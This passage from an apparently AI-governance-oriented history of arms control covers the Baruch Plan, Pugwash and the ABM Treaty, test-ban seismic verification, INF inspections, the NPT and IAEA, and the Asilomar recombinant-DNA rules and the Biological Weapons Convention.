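The hardest political question was what would happen before the plan took full effect. The United States had the only bombs, and the plan allowed it to go on making them at first. It would hand over information and plants in stages, but the consultants left the timetable to the negotiators. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures could save a capable country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The consultants replied that the American monopoly would end anyway, and that the United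 States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed during the transition. For the Soviet Union, the plan meant opening its territory to foreign geologists while the Americans kept their bombs.

### What Baruch changed and how the talks ended

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and made several changes before he spoke at the commission's opening session on 14 June 1946:

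| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Punishment** | Relied mainly on early warning and a balance of plants | Swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack |
| **Veto** | Left relations with the Security Council to later talks | No veto on atomic matters |
| **Mining and refining** | The Authority owns and runs them | Private industry has a larger role |
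| **First step** | Control of raw materials, with the timetable open | A survey of Soviet resources |

Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a decision to punish a state. Baruch wanted to remove that power for violations of the atomic agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think the argument over the veto mattered less than it seemed, because the only real penalty for a great power was war, and countries could threaten war without a vote. They give more weight to the order of the steps, which required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything important. The Americans could therefore have stopped partway and lost little.

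Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different plan on 19 June. States would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would oversee compliance.

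The Americans would not give up their atomic bombs until controls were working, and the Soviets would not accept the controls while the Americans still had the bombs. Neither plan offered a first step that was about equally risky for both sides.

Outside events made compromise harder. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, and Soviet pressure on Iran and Turkey increasingly alarmed American officials. By the middle of the year, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December the commission voted for the American proposal by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nobody doubted that the Soviet Union would block it in the Security Council.

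The commission continued to meet, but some of the plan's strongest supporters had given up. In 1947 Oppenheimer asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. The commission suspended its work in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe learn from the period

The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied these events for lessons about powerful new technologies, including AI. They relied mostly on published histories, especially Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, but also used some original documents. They organized the study by lesson and looked for episodes that showed how people formed beliefs and made decisions.

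Their most surprising lesson is that governments can adopt ideas that would normally sound absurd. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, formally proposed to give them up and let an international body own the world's uranium. They think four conditions made this possible: fear of the new weapon, the recent end of a terrible war, a wave of new international organisations, and the scientists' prestige.

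But support for international control was shallow. Some people backed it because they thought it could prevent a war. Others wanted to please the public, blame Moscow for failure or keep atomic policy inside their own department. Truman and Baruch quickly lost interest once the talks went badly. In less than a year, Stimson changed his mind several times about what to demand from the Soviets in return.

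Secrecy made policy worse even within the American government. A military plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. The authors also found that secrecy strengthened the officials who controlled information, who were often the people most opposed to cooperation. They advise technical experts to learn politics and find allies early, since both the spy scandal and Baruch's appointment caught the scientists unprepared.

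According to the study, the whole period amounts to a single observation, and one large shock could have changed the outcome. The analysis therefore gives more weight to how decisions came about than to the plan's failure. It also rests on much less evidence from the Soviet side. Patterns such as the harm done by secrecy are therefore fairly well supported for Washington in the 1940s, but the study cannot show how often radical plans succeed.

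### Whether agreement was ever possible

Zaidi and Dafoe believe there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. The two powers distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected different things from an agreement. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb within weeks of Hiroshima, long before Baruch presented the American plan. An agreement would have required him to stop while the United States still had atomic bombs, and to let foreigners run mines and plants inside a closed country. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to keep its lead for decades.

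People who see a missed opportunity usually point to 1944 and 1945. Bohr wanted to approach Stalin before the bomb was finished, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies. In September 1945 Stimson suggested a simpler bargain, in which the Soviets would not develop the bomb and the West would promise not to use it and share peaceful technology. Neither idea was seriously tried. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt's death also mattered, because he would probably have handled the issue differently from Truman.

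Groves's forecast is another reason to think that events could have gone differently. He expected the American monopoly to last about twenty years, but it lasted four. A better estimate might have made American leaders more willing to trade the monopoly away, because they would have had less to lose. But it might also have persuaded them to build bombs faster.

The disagreement is largely about what Stalin would have accepted, since he made Soviet atomic policy almost alone. An early approach would have told him little, because his spies had already informed him of the project. It could have reduced his suspicion, but he wanted equality with the United States, which gave him strong reasons to want a bomb whatever he was told. The evidence is fairly strong that Baruch's plan had almost no chance by June 1946. The original Acheson–Lilienthal plan would probably have failed too, since it also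 required foreign control of Soviet mines and left the Americans armed during the transition. A looser agreement in 1945 is harder to rule out, but it might not have stopped either country from building weapons.

### The six dates

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First warning | February 1939, Szilard's letter to Joliot-Curie |
| Expert community | Autumn 1945, when the scientists formed public groups |
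| Formal talks open | June 1946 |
| Agreed text | None |
| Entry into force | None |
| Working verification | None |

Szilard named a specific danger, but the control he asked for was secrecy among scientists. If only a call for control between governments counts, Bohr's memorandum of July 1944 is a better starting point, and the wait for formal talks was just under two years rather than more than seven.

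The date when the expert community formed is also debatable. Small groups had shared the main ideas inside the Manhattan Project since 1944, but secrecy kept them from working as a network, and they had almost no contact with Soviet colleagues. The Americans had a detailed technical plan by March 1946, three months before talks began, so a lack of expert preparation does not explain why the talks failed.

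Counting from Szilard's letter rather than the three governments' proposal of November 1945 adds almost seven years to the time it took states to reach later nuclear agreements. By that count, the partial test ban of 1963 took 24 years instead of 18.

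## How the arms control community formed and how long its treaties took, 1955–2026

The specialists who designed the Cold War nuclear treaties gave up the main aim of the 1946 plans, international control of atomic energy. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons by then, so the specialists looked for limits that two hostile governments could accept while keeping their arsenals. They came together between 1955 and 1961, partly at international meetings of scientists and partly in American research institutes.

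### Scientists from both sides meet

On 9 July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell–Einstein manifesto to the press in London. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before he died that April. Nine other scientists signed it, including Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whom Szilard had warned in 1939. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and it called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

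Before 1957, American and Soviet scientists had almost nowhere to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. In July of that year, twenty-two scientists, including seven from the United States and three from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The Pugwash conferences then became regular, and they are the best-known example of unofficial talks, in which experts from rival states meet without formally representing their governments.

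The Soviet government chose its delegates, watched them and hoped the conferences would spread its own views, although its control had loosened by the mid-1960s. The government's interest was also useful, because someone in Moscow was likely to hear what the Americans said. According to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), the discussions sometimes gave the two governments an informal channel for considering possible agreements.

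### The American strategists

Physicists had led the campaign of 1945, but economists, mathematicians and political scientists did much of the new thinking. Many worked at or for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California funded by the US Air Force. In the early 1950s the logician Albert Wohlstetter studied what a surprise attack would do to American bombers and found that they were badly exposed. He later studied the same question for missiles.

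After this finding, the strategists cared less about controlling the number of weapons than about whether the weapons would survive an attack. If each side can destroy the other's bombers on the ground, each has a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if neither wants a war. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that rivals therefore share an interest in making a first strike pointless for both.

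The same reasoning led the strategists to oppose missile defences. Suppose sides A and B each have 1,000 missiles, and A builds a defence that can stop 200. If B attacks with everything, 800 missiles get through. But if A strikes first and destroys 750 of B's missiles, B can fire back only 250, and 50 get through. So the defence is most valuable to A if A attacks first. B's simplest answer is to build more missiles, which speeds up the arms race.

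Most American officers found this idea odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler cites. It seemed to imply that the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles, and perhaps should not defend its own cities even if it could.

The strategists also had rivals outside the armed forces. Some writers had argued since 1946 that a country could fight and win a nuclear war much like any other. Others still wanted complete disarmament or a world government. Some scientists who favoured disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure, which gave the new approach allies beyond its own theorists.

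In the summer of 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences brought many of these people together near Boston to study arms control. Participants came from Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), RAND and the government. The academy's journal, *Daedalus*, published a special issue that autumn. The publisher rushed out an enlarged edition as a book, and its first printing of 20,000 copies sold out. The study also led to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), in which Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that arms control should aim to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it.

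By then some members already had access to the White House. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, had been staff director of a 1957 government study of civil defence and nuclear strategy, and came away convinced that no defence could protect the American people in a major nuclear war. He then joined President Eisenhower's science advisory committee. Eisenhower also had little faith in surviving such a war, saying "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Wiesner later became Kennedy's chief science adviser.

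In September 1961, about six years after the Russell–Einstein manifesto, Congress created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave the new field a permanent staff. By then the field also had textbooks and regular meetings with Soviet scientists, but it had not yet produced a treaty.

### Adler's case for the experts

Adler argues that this American community supplied the idea behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. In his account, the experts worked out the theory, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and contacts between specialists helped to spread it to the Soviet Union. He stresses that leaders had to rely on the experts' theories and models to judge how a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states might start, because nobody had experienced one.

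Missile defence is the clearest example. In January 1964 the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on it at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. In conversations that year, von Hippel writes, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts that a determined enemy could defeat such defences and that building them would feed the arms race, and they proposed a treaty. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January but became more sympathetic after further informal meetings. A smaller Soviet–American group under the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty continued the discussion from 1965 and met for ten years.

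Von Hippel names two senior Soviet scientists who helped persuade their government. Lev Artsimovich ran the country's research on nuclear fusion, and Mikhail Millionshchikov was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Both belonged to the Academy, which Soviet leaders respected and consulted.

Meanwhile the American government was divided over missile defence. In November 1964 the Soviet Union had paraded what looked like a missile defence system, and Congress and the armed forces wanted one too. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, opposed a large system, but in 1967 he announced a light one called Sentinel, with 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii and Alaska. Scientists campaigned against Sentinel, and in 1969 President Nixon replaced it with a plan mainly to protect missile silos. A Senate attempt to stop that plan failed on a tied vote. Herman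 Kahn, a strategist who supported missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence opposed it.

The community was always divided. Adler describes it as a collection of factions that agreed on enough to work together against common opponents. When Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York published an article in 1964 questioning the value of further weapons, Paul Nitze, another leading figure in nuclear policy, called it "outrageous" and "dirty pool." These divisions fit poorly with Cross's expectation that closely knit communities have the most influence.

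Disagreement may even have widened support for a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that people bring to such agreements: fewer weapons, a more stable balance, and an advantage over the rival. It argues that successful agreements have served several of these aims at once, citing the ABM Treaty. People with different aims could each find a reason to vote for that treaty.

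### The Cuban crisis and nuclear parity

The main alternative to Adler's account is that fear and military balance led to the agreements. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to war. Before the crisis, analysts at RAND had found that Soviet military planners seemed to have no interest in the American theories. Adler notes that another scholar, James Dougherty, saw signs of change afterwards. The two governments set up a direct communications link in June 1963 and initialled the partial test ban in July.

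Before the Cuban missile crisis, Schelling and others had already suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and diplomats had discussed a test ban since 1955. The crisis looks like one of Kingdon's policy windows, when events create an opening for existing proposals. It also gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more weapons, since they had backed down while far behind the United States in long-range missiles.

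By about 1969 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles, of which the Americans had 1,054. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened that November. Parity explains the timing well, because a country far behind will not want to freeze the numbers and one far ahead sees little need to. Adler himself lists several other Soviet motives in a footnote, including fear of American technology, better relations with the West, savings for the civilian economy and a wish to make equality with the United States official.

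Parity less easily explains why the two sides restricted missile defences so severely, since two equal powers could have limited offensive missiles and left defences alone. In June 1967 McNamara and President Johnson argued against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who disagreed and saw nothing wrong with a weapon that protected people. Five years later his government signed a treaty that allowed each country only two defended sites.

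Soviet policy changed after the experts had made their case, as Haas's theory requires. But other conditions changed in those years too. The Soviet system had technical problems, and leaders who had lost faith in it would have given up little by accepting limits. They also wanted some agreement with Washington, and American officials were making the same arguments as the American scientists. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied the episode in *Unarmed Forces*, thinks none of the other motives was decisive. But few records survive of the advice Soviet leaders received, so nobody can show which argument persuaded them.

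*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a later case study, takes a middle position. It treats the discussions, if they had any effect, as necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits on defences, but not for the treaty's final outcome, which also depended on the bargaining. The evidence seems to support little more than this. The experts probably influenced what the two governments agreed to limit, while the military balance had more influence on when they agreed.

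### Why an underground test can look like an earthquake

For the test ban, scientists had to determine whether anyone could hide a nuclear explosion. A test in the open air scatters radioactive particles that aircraft can collect far away, but a test deep underground can trap almost all of them. The United States showed this was possible in September 1957 with its first fully contained underground test, in Nevada.

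The main remaining evidence is the shaking of the ground. Earthquakes shake it too, so a monitoring system must detect an event and then identify its cause. Small explosions are often much easier to detect than to identify.

An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, so the first movement to reach any seismometer is a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which makes the first movement a push in some directions and a pull in others. One clear pull therefore rules out an explosion.

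When no station records a clear pull, an earthquake still looks like a possible bomb test. Wind, ocean waves and traffic constantly shake the ground and can hide the small first movement of a weak signal. The few stations that do record it may all lie in directions where the earthquake produced a push. A country that wanted to cheat could therefore hope that its test would pass for an earthquake.

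### What the Geneva experts proposed in 1958

On 1 July 1958, scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva to determine whether states could verify a test ban. In less than eight weeks, they finished a plan for 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and about ten ships, with instruments to detect ground movement, sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris.

The experts thought this system could usually detect underground explosions of five kilotons or more, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They expected it to distinguish most earthquakes of that size from explosions, but to leave between 20 and 100 a year in doubt. Inspectors would have to visit some of those sites to look for traces of a test.

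Formal talks among the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened on 31 October. Within weeks the plan was in trouble, because American underground tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed and earthquakes of the relevant size turned out to be more common. In January 1959 the American delegation said the system could not identify explosions smaller than about 20 kilotons. The RAND physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity might produce a signal hundreds of times weaker than one packed tightly in rock.

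Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were using science to get out of a deal, and for months they refused to discuss the new data. The scientists had agreed too early, based on the results of a single underground explosion, and the American government had accepted their report as a sound technical basis for a treaty.

### How the dispute over inspections ended

From then on, the argument was largely about how many inspections each country would have to accept a year. The United States at first wanted about 20 on Soviet territory. Moscow saw foreign inspectors as spies and preferred very few. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash jointly suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations as a partial way around this. In December, Khrushchev offered three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans came down to seven inspections, and neither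 side would move further.

The gap between three and seven inspections was small in technical terms. If 70 events a year remained unexplained, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would give them a 10 per cent chance of finding the test, and three would give them about 4 per cent. Inspectors would do better than chance because some events would look more suspicious than others, but seismologists could not show that seven was safe and three was not. Kennedy also needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, where many members thought even seven was too few.

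In July 1963 Khrushchev ended the dispute by accepting a ban that exempted underground tests, which allowed testing to continue. States went on to explode well over a thousand nuclear devices underground, and the two superpowers kept improving their warheads.

### The network behind the comprehensive ban

The one lasting benefit of the failed talks was American funding for seismological research and for about 120 standard seismic stations around the world. By the late 1960s seismologists had a better way to recognise explosions. They compared the long waves that travel along the earth's surface with the waves that travel through its interior. An explosion releases its energy quickly from a small space, so it produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake of the same apparent strength, which usually involves a larger area of rock. This comparison identified many events that the method of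 pushes and pulls could not.

In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for sharing seismic data. The group had no authority to negotiate a nuclear test ban, and for most of its existence no talks on a complete ban were under way. It met for twenty years and ran three large trials. In the first, in 1984, stations in dozens of countries sent in basic measurements of the events they detected. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. In the third, which began in 1995, a trial data centre processed signals almost as they arrived.

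Scientists outside the group also showed what was politically possible. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The American and Soviet governments had been arguing about foreign equipment on Soviet soil since 1958.

Negotiations for a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in January 1994, after the Cold War, and took two years and eight months. The negotiators could adapt a system that the experts had been testing since 1984, and many of the same people helped to build the permanent one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the result as an international network of 300 sensor stations. The network detects waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and samples the air for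 radioactive material. More than 20 stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, though its yield was less than a kiloton.

The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. Diallo (2014), in *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, suggests that negotiators choose such demanding terms when each country's restraint is worth little unless others join, because states want to protect themselves against those who would benefit without taking part. But a threshold that names particular states gives each of them a veto. The monitoring network already works, but inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

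### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the atomic energy agency

Most of the other treaties dealt with either who else might build a bomb or how many the superpowers could have. Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957, before the treaty on the first issue, whose inspections it now carries out. It was much weaker than the authority that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had designed in 1946, since it owned no mines or plants.

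Fear of the bomb was only part of Eisenhower's motive. Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that he also wanted to draw attention to the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, make the technology acceptable despite its risks, and strengthen American leadership. She concludes that states adopted the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most reliable ones available.

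By 1963 US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected eight more states, including Sweden, Japan and Australia, to be able to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this, and Carl Robichaud in *Asterisk* dates serious negotiations to 1965. The United States presented a draft treaty that August, and the Soviet Union presented its own in September. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

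At first, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was "more signal than barrier," in Robichaud's phrase. France and China refused to join, as did several states with weapons programmes. Later additions made the treaty more effective. India's nuclear test in 1974 led exporters to agree on which equipment they would sell only under IAEA inspection. Robichaud also credits American and Soviet pressure on allies, promises of protection, the threat of sanctions, and a growing belief that ordinary countries do not need the bomb. Strong rules took about three decades to develop around the treaty's original promise.

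### How long the treaties took

Negotiation times for the main nuclear treaties range from less than one year to more than nine:

| Treaty | Formal talks open | Text agreed | Negotiation time | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | May 1955 | July 1963 | 8 years 2 months | October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | June 1968 | 2 years 10 months | March 1970 |
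| SALT I, including the ABM Treaty | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months | October 1972 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years | June 1988 |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years 1 month | December 1994 |
| Comprehensive test ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | 2 years 8 months | Not in force |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | 11 months | February 2011 |

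How long each treaty took depends partly on which event is counted as the start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took ten years, counting from Ireland's first proposal at the United Nations in 1958. The partial test ban took less than five years, counting from the opening of three-power talks in October 1958. The SALT talks would have begun more than a year earlier, but the United States postponed them after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968.

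Politics also caused much of the delay in the 1980s. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in West Germany, and returned only in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to settle the issue of these missiles separately from the dispute over American missile defence, and the two sides had a text by December. START, which cut long-range weapons, remained tied to that dispute for longer. The Soviet Union broke up after START was signed, and the treaty could not enter into force until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had promised to give up the weapons on their soil.

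New START was quick partly because its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START, which had taken nine years. A treaty on a new subject, with no earlier treaty to copy, is more likely to take about as long as the test ban or START did, though two governments in a hurry might settle for something simpler.

### How inspectors told two missiles apart

INF Treaty inspectors had to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked alike. The treaty banned the SS-20, which had three warheads and could reach targets across Europe, but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a single warhead. Both travelled in closed launch canisters, and the Soviet army moved SS-25s into some former SS-20 bases. American officials worried that an SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20.

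Opening the canisters would have exposed Soviet secrets, so the inspectors measured neutrons outside them. The plutonium in a nuclear warhead constantly gives off neutrons, and many of them pass through the canister wall. Three warheads side by side produce a different pattern than one warhead does.

The procedure had four main steps:

1. In 1989 American specialists took reference readings from missiles that both sides agreed were SS-20s and SS-25s.
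2. At a base, inspectors measured the natural background of neutrons.
3. They placed a detector at agreed points outside a closed canister and counted neutrons for a fixed time. The detector contained tubes of helium-3, a gas that reacts with slow neutrons, inside plastic that slowed the neutrons down.
4. They compared the counts with the reference readings. A match with the SS-25 meant that the missile was allowed.

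Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the equipment could distinguish the missiles with little disruption to the base. It also revealed little to the Americans about how the warheads worked, whereas a detailed gamma-ray measurement might have revealed more. The method suited the inspectors' narrow task, since they only had to decide between two known missiles and had genuine examples of both. It would have been much less useful for finding a missile at an undeclared site.

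### How verification grew

Baker compares verification in three kinds of nuclear agreement and finds that the strongest system in each followed a weaker one. Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles by satellite, and presumably with spies, but did not inspect them on the ground. The INF Treaty added declarations of every missile and visits to check them. START then applied inspections to long-range missiles, which both governments were more sensitive about.

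The IAEA's work grew in a similar way, from research reactors to all the nuclear facilities in a country. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure samples, check the layout of buildings, and use cameras and seals to make sure that nobody diverts material to a weapon. This worked best at declared sites. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb at undeclared sites while the IAEA was inspecting the declared ones. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. According to Robichaud, it is in force in 140 states.

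These steps came from shocks as well as planning. Baker identifies the failure in Iraq as the main reason governments strengthened the system so much, and Robichaud gives India's test a similar role. Negotiators had known that inspectors would struggle to find hidden plants, but governments also wanted to protect commercial secrets, keep costs low and limit intrusion on their sovereignty. A visible failure made them more willing to accept stricter controls.

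Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind. Those systems detected every known attempt at serious cheating, but there were only a few. This shows that the systems can work, but it is too little evidence to estimate reliably how often they do. Any undiscovered violations would also be missing from the record. The evidence comes from states that had already agreed to be inspected, and those most likely to cheat may have stayed out.

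Detecting a violation did not always save the treaty either. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. The treaty's inspections had ended 18 years earlier, in 2001, as planned.

### Decline after the Cold War

For a few years after the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear scientists worked closely with Americans. Russian and American weapons laboratories ran joint projects to secure nuclear material, and Western governments paid for civilian research so that Russian weapons scientists would not sell their skills abroad. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, traces the early success of these programmes largely to contacts made before the Cold War ended. When both governments were unsure what they wanted, people who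 already knew each other could tell them where cooperation was possible.

Many of the programmes later faltered. The usual explanation is high politics and changing national interests. The thesis adds that Russian scientists lost money and standing, and that disputes between government departments worsened existing divisions among the experts. Soviet scientists had influenced policy partly because their leaders respected them, and poorly paid scientists in a collapsing economy no longer had the same access. This supports Haas's view that experts are most influential in times of confusion, but also suggests that their influence can fade when the confusion ends.

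Congress merged the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department in 1999. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, ending the agreement that Adler had used to show what experts could achieve. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) described near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with Russia and China as dim because of both countries' recent behavior.

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so anyone who joined either country's inspection teams after that never inspected the other side's missiles under the treaty. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, the only extension its terms permitted, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Fujimoto and Benz record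 that the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor in place.

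## Laboratory rules, weapons bans and inspections in biology and chemistry

Biology and chemistry are harder to police than nuclear technology. Inspectors can count missiles, and few places can make plutonium or enriched uranium, but people can grow a weapon from a vial of bacteria, and ordinary factories use many of the ingredients of poison gas. From the late 1960s, scientists and governments tried three kinds of control. Molecular biologists wrote safety rules for their own laboratories. Governments banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and later banned chemical weapons and set up an inspectorate.

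### How biologists paused their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object that escaped bacteria might carry the tumour genes into people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

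In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard about an easy way to copy foreign genes inside bacteria. They voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences. Their letter, which the journal *Science* published in September, warned that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked the academy to study the problem.

In July 1974 Berg, who led the academy's committee, and ten colleagues published a second letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines. Several signers led the field, so they were delaying their own work. The pause lasted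 about seven months, with no known violations.

### What the Asilomar meeting decided

In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could start again. Nobody could measure the risk, since no accident had ever happened. The participants estimated it instead, and matched each level of risk to a level of containment:

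| Estimated risk | When it applied | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The hazard was no greater than in ordinary work with microbes | Standard laboratory practice |
| Low | The organism was new but unlikely to behave more dangerously | Lab coats, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for some steps |
| Moderate | The organism might cause disease or disturb the environment | Gloves, limited access, air pressure that keeps microbes in |
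| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste |

The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, as a second barrier in case any escaped from the building. The participants still wanted to put off some experiments, including those with genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

Agreement was hard to reach. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without new rules. On the last evening, the lawyers explained that scientists might have to pay damages if their experiments hurt someone. The next morning, a large majority accepted the statement.

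NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, three years after the vote in New Hampshire. They turned Asilomar's approach into detailed rules, and universities had to set up committees to apply them. For some experiments, the guidelines required weakened bacteria of which no more than one in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. Breeding a suitable strain took much longer than the Asilomar participants had expected.

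### Why the rules came quickly and what they left out

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1973, and many of them depended on NIH funding, so NIH could make the rules a condition of its grants without waiting for Congress or a treaty. The commercial stakes were also small. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, was two months old when NIH issued its guidelines.

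The pause probably helped too, because even researchers who disliked the proposed rules had stopped work in 1974 and needed an agreement to resume. In most negotiations, opponents of a rule can carry on as before while the talks continue.

Critics object that the people who wrote the rules wanted to do the experiments themselves. The organisers of Asilomar left biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and gave the public no part in the decision. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and bills in Congress to extend them failed.

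Other biologists came to think the rules were too strict, and NIH began to relax them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe. Asilomar is therefore a good example of how scientists can act before they understand a risk. It is weaker evidence that self-regulation can contain a serious danger, because the danger turned out to be smaller than the scientists had feared.

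### The biological weapons ban

A treaty banning biological weapons, a subject Asilomar had set aside, took effect a month after the meeting. Britain had proposed such a ban in July 1969. Diplomats usually dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, but Britain wanted a separate treaty because it expected disputes over inspecting the chemical industry to delay a joint one for years.

That November President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the United States had nuclear weapons and gained nothing from developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Military officials also doubted that the weapons were reliable. The decision fits both main theories of expert influence, because a scientist supplied the argument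 and the government had little to lose by accepting it.

The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons in March 1971, and negotiators had a text of the Biological Weapons Convention by September, a little over two years after the British draft. The convention entered into force in March 1975 and was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons.

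The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intent, as with nuclear plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, attributes the lack of monitoring to the weapons' low military value. Powerful countries thought they had better weapons, so they cared less about whether others complied. Nixon privately called the convention a "jackass treaty."

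### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. It employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used the new genetic techniques to make pathogens harder to treat. The most serious misuse of the Asilomar scientists' discovery was therefore already under way while they were discussing accidents. Some Soviet biologists later said they had heard that the Americans were probably cheating as well.

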